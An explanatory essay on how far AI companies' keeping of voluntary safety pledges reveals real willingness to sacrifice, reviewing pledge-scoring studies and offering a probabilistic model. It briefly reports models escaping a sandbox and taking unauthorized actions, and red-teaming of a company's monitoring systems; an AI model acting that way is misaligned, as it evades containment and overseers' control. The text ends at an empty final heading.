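# Telling willingness from circumstance when AI companies keep voluntary safety pledges

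## What AI companies have pledged, and why keeping a pledge may not show willingness

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise about safety that the law doesn't require an AI company to make. Since 2023 the largest developers have made many, including pledges to test their models before release, protect them from theft, and withhold them when the risk is too high. The obvious way for outsiders to judge whether the companies mean these pledges is to watch whether they keep them.

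Keeping a pledge may not show that a company was willing to hold back a dangerous model. Suppose a company promises in March not to release any model that its own tests rate as dangerous. It already has such a model, finished and tested, and it releases nothing through May. In June it emerges that the company had too few chips to serve the model to customers during that time, because its existing products were using all its machines. The company kept its pledge, but an observer can't tell whether it would have done so with enough chips.

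Not much. A company that meant to break the promise on the first day it could would have spent the spring in nearly the same way. (Nearly, because shortages are rarely absolute: a company desperate to launch might have rented chips at a ruinous price, or cut off some existing customers.)

When people talk about keeping promises, they ordinarily don't distinguish between several things that matter here. *Compliance* is conduct that matches the words of a pledge, whatever the reason for it. This company complied for three months. *Restraint* is delaying or not doing something that would go against a pledge, in this case releasing the model. An *external constraint* is a circumstance outside the pledge that prevents the company from breaking it or makes breaking it less attractive, such as the chip shortage. The *baseline* is what the company would have done without the pledge. It had no chips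 to spare and would have released nothing anyway, so the pledge did not change what it did that spring.

*Willingness* is the largest cost the company would bear to keep the pledge if it were free to break it. Suppose the model would have earned $200 million a month. If the company had had the chips and nothing else had stood in the way, holding back for three months would have cost it $600 million, and an observer could have concluded that its willingness was at least that much. Without the chips, the company gave up nothing, so the observer can conclude only that its willingness is zero or more, though the true figure may be enormous. This is unfortunate for an honest company, because the observer can't distinguish it from a dishonest one until the chips arrive.

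### How a model is built

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Developers build one in stages, and which stage a company holds back matters a lot. The first and usually largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast amount of writing and code, using thousands of chips for weeks or months. In post-training, developers refine the model, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good attempts. The last stage is release, when customers get access and the company needs chips to serve them. Between the end of training and release, the company can also use the model internally, for instance to help build the next one.

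A delay at one stage of development need not slow the others. Rojas reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) that when Anthropic postponed a pretraining run in November 2026, the delay affected only an unreleased generation of Claude models and left the products on sale unchanged. Companies can also make models more capable by means other than pretraining. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed to growing evidence that the gains from larger pretraining runs might be running out, and to companies turning to "reasoning" at inference time, which means using more computation while the model works on an answer. So a company could postpone pretraining and keep improving the models it already has.

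### The pledges, 2023 to 2026

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies had agreed to voluntary safeguards: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Quartz, they promised to have people inside and outside the company test their systems before release, to share information about risks with governments, researchers and each other, to develop watermarks or other marks for AI-generated content, and to report publicly what their systems can and cannot do. Nobody had yet settled which systems needed testing or how anyone would enforce the promises.

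The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. Most of the same companies signed, along with IBM and others. According to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*, they agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during training, and to set thresholds above which they would consider a risk intolerable. In the extreme case, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold. This is a much bigger promise than publishing a test, but it leaves the companies some discretion. They set the thresholds themselves, added that their approaches "may evolve in the future", and kept the right to withhold sensitive commercial information from the public.

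Individual companies publish their own versions, called safety frameworks, which specify which model capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's August 2026 announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, reports preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of cyberattack capability that the framework labels Critical. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic also wrote a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for a Californian law known as SB 53. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes the two documents as proof that the company will write one submission for the law and a different one "for real". Only the Responsible Scaling Policy counts as a pledge here, because Anthropic is obeying the law when it does what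 SB 53 requires.

The pledges of autumn 2026 were about the speed of AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He committed Anthropic on its own to only one step, embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with nearly the same access as employees. The other two steps, common limits among companies in democratic countries and an understanding with authoritarian governments, need other parties to agree. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence contains similar steps.

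Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, contained a new rule for Anthropic as well as the pretraining delay. According to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), after training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it in research on making future models more capable. The rule applies to how the company uses a finished model internally, where outsiders see least, and does not restrict training or release.

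OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, under which developers would show that their safeguards are adequate before building more powerful systems. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, and called on other leading developers to commit to the same, as Anews reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

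Breaking any of these promises carries no penalty in itself. OpenAI left open how its proposed limits would be enforced and what part governments might play, as the Greek outlet InfoCom pointed out in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The research paper *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a developer stop certain work whenever its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that other developers then stop related work, and that all of them resume only once they reach certain safety thresholds. In the wholly voluntary version of the scheme, public pressure keeps developers to it. But the public can press a company only if it can see the company breaking its word or has reason to think the company's good behaviour is temporary.

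### Doing, spending and refraining

Some pledges are promises to do something, such as run a test, publish a report or let an evaluator in. These are the easiest to check, because the report either exists or doesn't. It is harder to judge how well a company has kept its promise. thezvi thinks the commitment to embed evaluators is excellent but that the companies have fallen short of it, letting evaluators in without the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. The major companies also already test their models before release, and in his view it "would be insane" not to. If he is right, a company that keeps a promise to test is only doing what any sane company would do, so it has not shown what it would sacrifice for safety.

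In other pledges, a company promises to spend a share of its compute (the chips and running time available for training and serving models), staff or money. Checking such a pledge requires knowing the amount spent and the total it came from, and the company usually holds both numbers. In the closest recent example, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees, including some of its senior technical leaders, to safety projects. Moving 100 people would disrupt a technical staff of 500 much more than one of 5,000. Some of what the company is paying for would also be worth having without any pledge. Its restricted computing clusters make it harder for a thief to copy a dangerous model, but also for a competitor to copy the company's methods. An observer who attributes the whole cost to safety is therefore overcounting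 by an unknown amount.

Some pledges are promises not to train a model, release it or use it in a certain way, such as the Seoul clause and the 14-day wait. When a company doesn't do one of these things, its pledge is only one possible reason. To learn anything from a missing release, an observer has to know that the company could have released the model, roughly when it would have done so, and what it lost by waiting. With some promises, it is hard even to tell whether they have come into force. Amodei writes that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise takes effect only when a belief inside the company changes. thezvi sees no explanation of why Amodei would notice that he had been wrong and then stop, and it is hard to think what an outsider could check in the meantime.

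### What else can hold a company back

According to thezvi, Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that puts it at a disadvantage and sometimes does not, and at other times circumstances force its decision "in ways that are not obvious". Five kinds of circumstance recur with AI companies.

The constraint in the invented case is scarce compute, and OpenAI was in a fairly similar situation in September 2026. Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival companies. At the same time, heavy use of Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, as Siddiqui reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). The report does not present the shortage as a motive for the pause. Still, a company in that position can shift some of its chips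 from training to paying customers, so it gives up less by pausing training than a company with idle machines would.

Rivals can make a pledge harder or easier to keep. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be happier if both slowed down. A company that holds back while its rivals move at full speed loses ground. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, which is why he regards a six-week delay as substantial. If the nearest rival has stalled, because of a failed training run or a pause of its own, a company gives up much less by waiting six weeks, so the delay is much weaker evidence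 of willingness.

If a company holds back a model because the government ordered it to, that doesn't show it would have done so by choice. The legislation Amodei proposes would allow such orders by letting regulators block a model's release, or even its training, when they judged the risk unacceptable. So far, the White House has mostly discouraged a slowdown. The Los Angeles Times lists President Trump's resistance and the administration's wish to stay ahead of China among the obstacles. A company that slows down despite that kind of pressure gives stronger evidence of willingness than one that slows down under orders.

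Pauses that follow incidents are harder to classify. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where the company was running it. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, one involving unauthorized actions by its model Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares the two companies' responses. According to Axios, Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause. "Forced" may be a little strong, since a reckless company could have carried on. But after a public failure, engineers need time to find the fault, and customers and politicians are watching, so even a company with little willingness might stop for a few weeks. This is presumably why Amodei took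 care to say that no incident caused the November delay.

Investors often discourage caution, but they may sometimes reward it. Anthropic and OpenAI both spent 2026 preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI postponed its listing beyond the end of the year while it continued its safety work. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading only on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day it announced a delay in training its latest model, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading is very weak evidence, and the price may have moved for other reasons. But if shareholders do reward caution, a cautious company is giving up less than it appears to.

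Amodei wants a "Race to the Top", in which job candidates, customers and the press favour companies with responsible practices until competitors have to copy them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided it for them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, the same companies will behave more safely, but their behaviour will be weaker evidence of willingness, because even a company with none will be cautious once caution gives it a commercial advantage.

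## How pledge-keeping is scored and what the scores show

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check of whether companies kept their 2023 White House pledges. Other researchers have graded the safety frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit, or the companies' safety practices in general. All of these scores measure compliance or something close to it, and how much we can learn from them about willingness depends on what the researchers award points for.

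### From eight promises to 30 questions

Seven companies made the White House pledges in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. All 16 made essentially the same eight commitments. They agreed to test their models by red-teaming, which means attacking a model in search of dangerous behaviour, and to share information, mark AI-generated content and report publicly. They also agreed to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it. The other three commitments were to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, research risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

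The pledges don't specify how much of any of this is enough, so Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each based on a verbatim excerpt from the pledges. Public reporting had the most indicators, with seven, and rewards for reporting flaws had the fewest, with two. Scoring 16 companies required 480 answers. For each one, the researchers looked for evidence that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, searching by hand and then with an AI search tool to find pages they had missed. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of the four researchers scored every answer independently, giving a source and a quotation each time, and all four discussed the disagreements.

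One indicator shows how this works in practice. The seventh commitment includes the words "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", meaning the staff who deal with abuse of a product. The researchers gave a company the point only if it explicitly identified such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google and Inflection got the point because they had built trust and safety assessments into their launch preparations and authorised the teams to use a full range of tools against malicious actors. Amazon described training its employees in fairness and privacy, which did not count. OpenAI and Anthropic both got zero. Anthropic had said that speeding up safety work was a goal of the whole company, but the researchers found nothing about empowering a trust and safety team.

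Inflection scores higher on this question than the two companies with the highest totals. Its team may have had more authority than theirs, or Inflection may just have happened to publish a paragraph that met the scoring criterion.

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 75.6%. The paper describes this as substantial agreement, but two people answering yes-or-no questions by coin toss would agree on about half. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the pledges and how they applied to each company. The group settled the remaining 117 answers by discussion, and a different group might have settled some of them differently.

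### Who scored well

OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each got 67%. No other company scored above 53%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The average was 53% (52% in the abstract that Wang and colleagues published with the conference version).

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 44.6% for those that signed in September. It is tempting to conclude that the early volunteers were more committed. Wang and colleagues suggest something else: both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the first group's ordinary business probably fitted the pledges better to begin with. If so, these companies earned some of their lead by carrying on as before. (Researchers who study treaties have the same trouble with countries that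 choose to sign, and have developed ways of dealing with it.)

Another possible explanation for the early signatories' higher scores is membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Six of the seven belong to it, and they average 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, doesn't belong and scored 36.7%, lower than the average September signatory. One company is very little evidence, but Inflection is the only one that separates signing early from belonging to the Forum, and its score doesn't support the idea that early signing matters. Membership also earns points directly. Amazon got two of its 20 points because it belongs to the Forum, one for sharing information with other companies and one for joining a forum that shares information about risks.

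Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, whichever of the paper's two averages is used. The abstract gives 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero, while the results section gives 22.9%. The two averages differ because one passage lists Palantir among the zeros, while the score table gives it all three points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two points out of three.

Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated content, the highest for any commitment, but several got full scores because they don't make audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Anthropic got four of its 24 points because it doesn't make these models, and it scored 20 out of 26, or 77%, on the other questions.

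The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study, evidently this one, as showing companies' "highest commitment" to marking content and their lowest to weight security. These results may not reflect how much the companies cared, though "commitment" could easily be read that way. Most of the companies that mark their content follow a shared industry standard, which makes marking easier to do and to document, and a company that guards its weights well has good reason not to describe how.

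### The frameworks promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and four more had joined by February 2025, when the UK government last updated its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised, among other things, to publish a safety framework, which should be about the easiest kind of pledge to check. When the frameworks came due that month, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original 16, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to keep some part of the promise.

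METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a running list of published frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An early version had 11, and by December 2025 Nvidia had brought the number to 12 out of 20 signatories. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight signatories that had broken the promise.

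Sixty percent of the signatories kept the promise to publish a safety framework, though some would have done so anyway. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023, eight months before the summit. Anthropic published its own that year, so the promise to publish required nothing new of it.

Reviewers differ on how complete the frameworks are. METR found that all 12 describe safeguards for released models, nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. The frameworks from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI give no conditions for halting development, although all four companies had promised in Seoul "not to develop or deploy" a model whose risks they could not contain.

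Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same 12 companies' frameworks much more harshly. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score only 54%. The standard is demanding for such a young industry, as the researchers acknowledge, but some of the gaps would be serious by any standard. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most hedged major steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate".

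The same sentence can easily earn a tick from METR for including a halting clause and low marks from Stelling and colleagues. A company can comply with "we may consider pausing" by briefly considering a pause, even if it never pauses. Even a precise framework is a standard that the company wrote for itself. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that developers decide what safety means, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results.

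### Grading safety practice as a whole

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has a broader scope. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, from public documents and an optional company survey. Seven outside experts graded each company in six domains, which had 37 indicators in total. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

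A company can get a bad grade for neglecting something it never promised, so these are not strictly compliance scores. An average can also hide what happens to the pledge that matters most. In the same edition, the institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with this retreat. Yet Anthropic's overall score barely changed, from 2.67 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to 2.66, and its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-.

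The institute praises Anthropic's framework for its detail and its commitments to outside audits. The experts presumably weighed these against the weaker pause pledge, which is a reasonable way to grade a safety programme. But a promise to pause alone while rivals carry on is probably the most expensive one a company could make, so anyone trying to judge willingness would want to see the change to that pledge separately.

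### What earns a point

Wang and colleagues give a company zero when they find no adequate public evidence that it kept a pledge, whatever the reason. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, requires companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven in private and score nothing. Amazon, for example, got no point for a programme to detect insider threats because the researchers found no evidence of one specific to its Nova models. As one of the world's largest cloud companies, Amazon probably makes some effort to stop its staff from stealing those models. Anthropic got the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentions an insider risk programme.

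Wang and colleagues recognize this limitation but defend scoring companies only on what they publish. They argue that this is fair because the companies made their pledges publicly to a government and have said they support transparency. It also treats companies more equally and lets each one control its own score. The researchers accept that publishing every detail of a company's security would help thieves. But every weight-security indicator was met by at least one company, so they think the others could probably disclose more without harm. This is a good argument for grading companies on how well they report what they do, but a zero can still mean either that a company didn't take a measure or that it didn't disclose it.

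A company can earn the same point for a token effort as for a serious one. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum on AI safety because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Meta got the point for protecting children because it had partnerships with two child-protection organisations, even though its platforms use end-to-end encryption, which hides child sexual exploitation from anyone looking for it. Wang and colleagues chose to credit constructive steps even when the company also did something that undermined them.

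OpenAI's point for internal red-teaming has a similar weakness. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first pledges, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower told the Post that staff "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". Wang and colleagues had ruled out press reports as evidence, so the Post's report could not affect the score. Even if they had allowed press reports, a yes-or-no question about whether a company tests its models can't show that the testing was rushed.

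Vague promises are also easier to keep. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that the pledge on bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) was so loosely worded that a company could exclude many problems with its models and arguably still comply. He said OpenAI's programme excluded issues with its models, in breach of the commitment. Wang and colleagues, using evidence up to the end of 2024, gave OpenAI both points for this commitment. The programme may have changed between the two assessments, or Wang and colleagues may have read the pledge differently.

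The clearest lapse in Transformer's report involved a more specific promise, that the companies' red-teaming would give significant attention to a list of dangers, including a model's ability to copy itself. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for this. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company didn't specifically test for self-replication but did assess whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be considered a precursor. This reply has some merit, since a model that can't break into other computers will have more trouble spreading to them, but it justifies a different test from the one Meta had agreed to. Wang and colleagues later gave both companies zero for the range of risks their red-teaming covered.

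This lapse may be better evidence about willingness than most of the points the companies earned. Keeping an easy promise shows only that a company will make a small effort, but breaking one it was free to keep suggests that it would not make even that effort. A test for self-replication would probably have been easy for a company of Meta's size. The inference fails, though, if Meta honestly believed that its cyberattack tests covered the same danger.

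The scores also depend on how much each indicator counts. Wang and colleagues weight all 30 equally, so public reporting makes up 23% of the total and weight security 10%, because they drew seven indicators from the first commitment and three from the second. If each of the eight commitments counts equally instead, the figures in their table give an overall average of 49%, and Microsoft, with 74%, moves ahead of Google, with 72%. OpenAI and Anthropic stay at the top and Apple at the bottom. Readers can try other weights because the researchers published all 480 scores with their reasons. They can't do this with the Future of Life Institute's index, because the institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential.

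A company can also improve its compliance by rewriting the promise. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive versions of the frameworks and finds, for instance, that Anthropic removed a commitment to delete model weights. A scorer who reads only the latest version will miss such removals.

### The White House Accord and the missing baseline

Even a perfect record of what companies do would not show what they would have done without their pledges. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify whether the commitment changed what they did. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is recent enough for an observer to try to track such changes from the start.

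President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord in late September 2026. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four measures at length. Each company is to:

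- run "robust internal controls" that monitor its models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
- empower an internal team to make sure the controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them as well;
- set up an independent committee of its board to oversee all this and receive the reports.

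According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the document names no common auditor and no single method of testing.

Some of the companies were already doing much of this. The table compares the first three measures with the signatories' earlier practice. The framework column comes from METR. The other two columns draw mainly on the Future of Life Institute, with details from Stelling and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and METR's list of its own reviews.

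| Signatory | Controls in its framework, December 2025 | Internal checks | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability thresholds; conditions for halting release and development | Executive risk role described in detail | METR reviewed a sabotage risk report and attacked its monitoring systems, March 2026 |
| OpenAI | Capability thresholds; conditions for halting release and development | Safety Advisory Group, which leadership can override | Strong external testing |
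| Google | Capability thresholds; conditions for halting release and development | Unclear who can halt a release independently of executives | External red-teaming by the end of 2024 |
| Meta | Capability thresholds; conditions for halting release and development | No auditing mechanism for its framework | External red-teaming by the end of 2024 |
| xAI | Capability thresholds; conditions for halting release | No evidence of a meaningful safety team | Unclear |
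| Nvidia | Conditions for halting development, but no capability thresholds | Some provision for accountability | External red-teaming by the end of 2024 |

The first measure adds the least because, according to METR, all six frameworks already covered cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. But a framework can list the right dangers and still have controls that fail. The promise to prevent unintended hacking addresses this problem more directly, and it came after models at both OpenAI and Anthropic had got out of their test environments or taken unauthorised actions.

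Outside assessment was also well under way at some of the companies. Six months before Anthropic signed the Accord, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the company's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to let in embedded evaluators. Foxxe Labs' *Frontier AI Labs Launch Coordinated Misalignment Risk Assessment Initiative*, a much weaker source, describes a METR pilot that began in February and also included Google and Meta. But the external red-teaming in the table falls short of the Accord's audit, because red-teamers try to make a model misbehave, while the auditor is supposed to find out whether the company would notice and respond.

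The board committees are harder to compare. METR found accountability provisions in all 12 frameworks it studied, but that category covers several kinds of internal and external oversight, so it doesn't show which companies had an independent board committee.

Suppose someone scores the Accord in 2027 the way the 2023 pledges were scored, and Anthropic and xAI each get a point for having an outside auditor. Anthropic could have earned its point with work it was already commissioning. xAI would have changed much more for the same point if it had to hire its first auditor, open its systems and build a team to deal with the findings. To capture that difference, a scorer would need to record what each company was doing in September 2026 and award points for changes after that.

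Even then, the Accord would not be the cause of every change. The Future of Life Institute found that companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. A company that hires an auditor in 2027 may be responding to the Accord, a new law, its investors or its last security breach. Comparing it with a similar company that didn't sign would help, but there are few such companies because the six signatories include most of the leading American developers.

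### What a high score says about willingness

A high score shows that a company took many of the steps it promised and left public evidence that others can check. Some of those steps probably had downsides for the company. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models to assess the risks. A company that gives this access risks officials finding something embarrassing or asking for changes, although it may also gain some goodwill in Washington. By contrast, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is close to advertising. Wang and colleagues attribute this reporting to market forces.

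A company's total score doesn't account for how much the company gave up to take each step or whether it would have taken that step anyway. An observer would need to know both to estimate the company's willingness. The largest sacrifice it made only because of the pledge would then set a minimum for that willingness. For most of the 25 points that OpenAI earned, the public evidence shows neither, so its 83% score can't show that it would give up more for safety than Meta, which scored 67%.

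The gap is widest for the pledges that could require the most sacrifice from a company. None of the 30 indicators measures whether a company delayed or withheld a model, because the 2023 commitments did not require it to. The Seoul commitments do, but the framework scores are based on what companies have written about halting, and a company can write a strong halting policy years before it has to follow it.

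## How to infer willingness from restraint

A halting policy requires no sacrifice from a company until the company wants to train or release a model that the policy rules out. Each such occasion is an episode. What an observer can learn from an episode depends on how much the company would gain by breaking its pledge (*b*) and on its willingness (*w*), the most it would give up to keep the pledge. A company that is free to choose keeps its pledge when *b* is at most *w* and breaks it when *b* is larger.

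If a company is free to break its pledge, holding back shows that *w* ≥ *b*, and breaking it shows that *w* < *b*. If the company holds back because it has no other option, the observer learns nothing about *w*, however large *b* was.

### Three episodes

Suppose a company has promised not to release models that fail a certain safety test. In March it has a model that fails, plenty of chips and no other obstacle to release. It forgoes a $50 million gain by holding the model back, so *w*, the most it would give up to keep the promise, is at least $50 million. In July it has a much better model that also fails, and releasing it would be worth $900 million. But the company has no chips to serve it with, so we can't infer anything about *w* from the lack of a release. In November the chips have arrived, a third model fails the test, and the company releases it anyway for a gain of $300 million,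 so *w* is below $300 million. Together, the March and November decisions put *w* between $50 million and $300 million.

The only thing about the company that changed between July and November was its supply of chips. An observer who didn't know about the chip shortage would have concluded in July that the company would give up $900 million for safety, and would probably have written in November that it had abandoned its principles.

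Outsiders have to estimate *b* as the gain the company expected when it decided, even if that expectation turned out to be wrong. The careful approach is to use the low end of the estimate when the company holds back and the high end when it breaks the pledge. If the March gain was between $40 million and $80 million, and the November gain between $200 million and $450 million, the range for *w* widens to between $40 million and $450 million. If a company had nothing to gain by breaking its pledge, for example because the model was a dud, then holding back shows nothing about its willingness, even if the choice was completely free.

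Economists have a similar problem when they estimate what people would pay for something with no market price. Hanemann, Loomis and Kanninen (1991), in *Statistical Efficiency of Double-Bounded Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation*, studied surveys that ask each person whether they would pay a given amount, then ask again with a higher amount after a yes or a lower one after a no. Using a survey of Californians about wetlands in the San Joaquin Valley, they showed that the second question can make the estimates much more precise. The same reasoning helps identify which episodes deserve the most attention. Once *w* lies between $50 million and $300 million, an episode with $150 million at stake will narrow the range whichever way the company decides. If the company holds back when only $10 million is at stake, the range doesn't change. Observers of AI companies can't set the amount at stake,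 but they can choose which episodes to investigate.

They should also keep a separate range for each pledge. A company might give up a fortune to avoid helping someone build a biological weapon and almost nothing to publish a report on time.

### When nobody knows whether the company was free

The bounds depend on knowing whether the company could have broken its pledge. An outsider can usually only guess, so the calculation has to use probabilities. For simplicity, suppose that companies are either willing or unwilling to make the sacrifice in question, and that the observer initially considers the two equally likely. When free to break the pledge, a willing company holds back 95% of the time and an unwilling one 10%. When a constraint makes breaking it impossible, both always hold back.

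If there are 1,000 willing companies and 1,000 unwilling ones, and the chance of a constraint is 80%, then 800 companies in each group can't act and 200 can. Among the willing companies, all 800 that can't act hold back, and so do 190 of the 200 that can, which makes 990. Among the unwilling companies, the 800 that can't act hold back, and so do 20 of the other 200, which makes 820. In total, 1,810 companies hold back, and 990 of them are willing. Seeing a company hold back therefore raises the probability that it is willing from 50% to 990/1,810, or about 55%.

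If the chance of a constraint is only 10%, the same calculation gives 100 + 855 = 955 willing companies that hold back and 100 + 90 = 190 unwilling ones. The probability that a company that holds back is willing is then 955/1,145, or about 83%. In general, if *c* is the chance of a constraint, a willing company holds back with probability *c* + 0.95(1 − *c*) and an unwilling one with probability *c* + 0.10(1 − *c*). With even starting odds, the probability of willingness is the first of these divided by their sum.

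| Chance of a constraint | Willing company holds back | Unwilling company holds back | Probability of willingness after restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 10% | 90% |
| 10% | 95.5% | 19% | 83% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 55% | 64% |
| 80% | 99% | 82% | 55% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

A breach is much easier to interpret. Only a free company can break its pledge, so the chance of a constraint doesn't affect the calculation. When free, an unwilling company is 18 times as likely as a willing one to break its pledge (90% against 5%). A breach lowers the probability of willingness to about 5% in every row except the last, where a breach can't happen.

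The 95%, the 10% and the even odds are all invented. An observer who starts with a 20% probability that the company is willing ends at 23% after seeing restraint if the chance of a constraint is 80%, and at 56% if that chance is 10%. *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another* (Khemlani and Oppenheimer, 2010) lists four things that determine how far one possible cause of an event should reduce belief in another. They are the starting probability of each cause, how reliably each produces the event, whether the causes tend to occur together, and how many there are. An observer of an AI company has to make an assumption about each of them.

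The assumption most likely to fail is that constraints are equally common among willing and unwilling companies. A cautious company might order fewer chips because it expects to hold some models back. Suppose willing companies face a constraint 90% of the time and unwilling ones 70%. The average is still 80%, but restraint raises the probability of willingness to 58% instead of 55%. If the rates are reversed, restraint raises it only to 52%.

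Another mistake is to count one long constraint as many episodes. If a company holds back five times, and each time there is a separate 80% chance of a constraint, the probability that it is willing rises to 72%. But if a single chip shortage either lasted through all five occasions or never existed, the probability is only 54%, so the five occasions provide about as much evidence as one. The figure is slightly lower than after one occasion because even a willing company, if unconstrained, would probably have slipped occasionally.

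### Partial constraints

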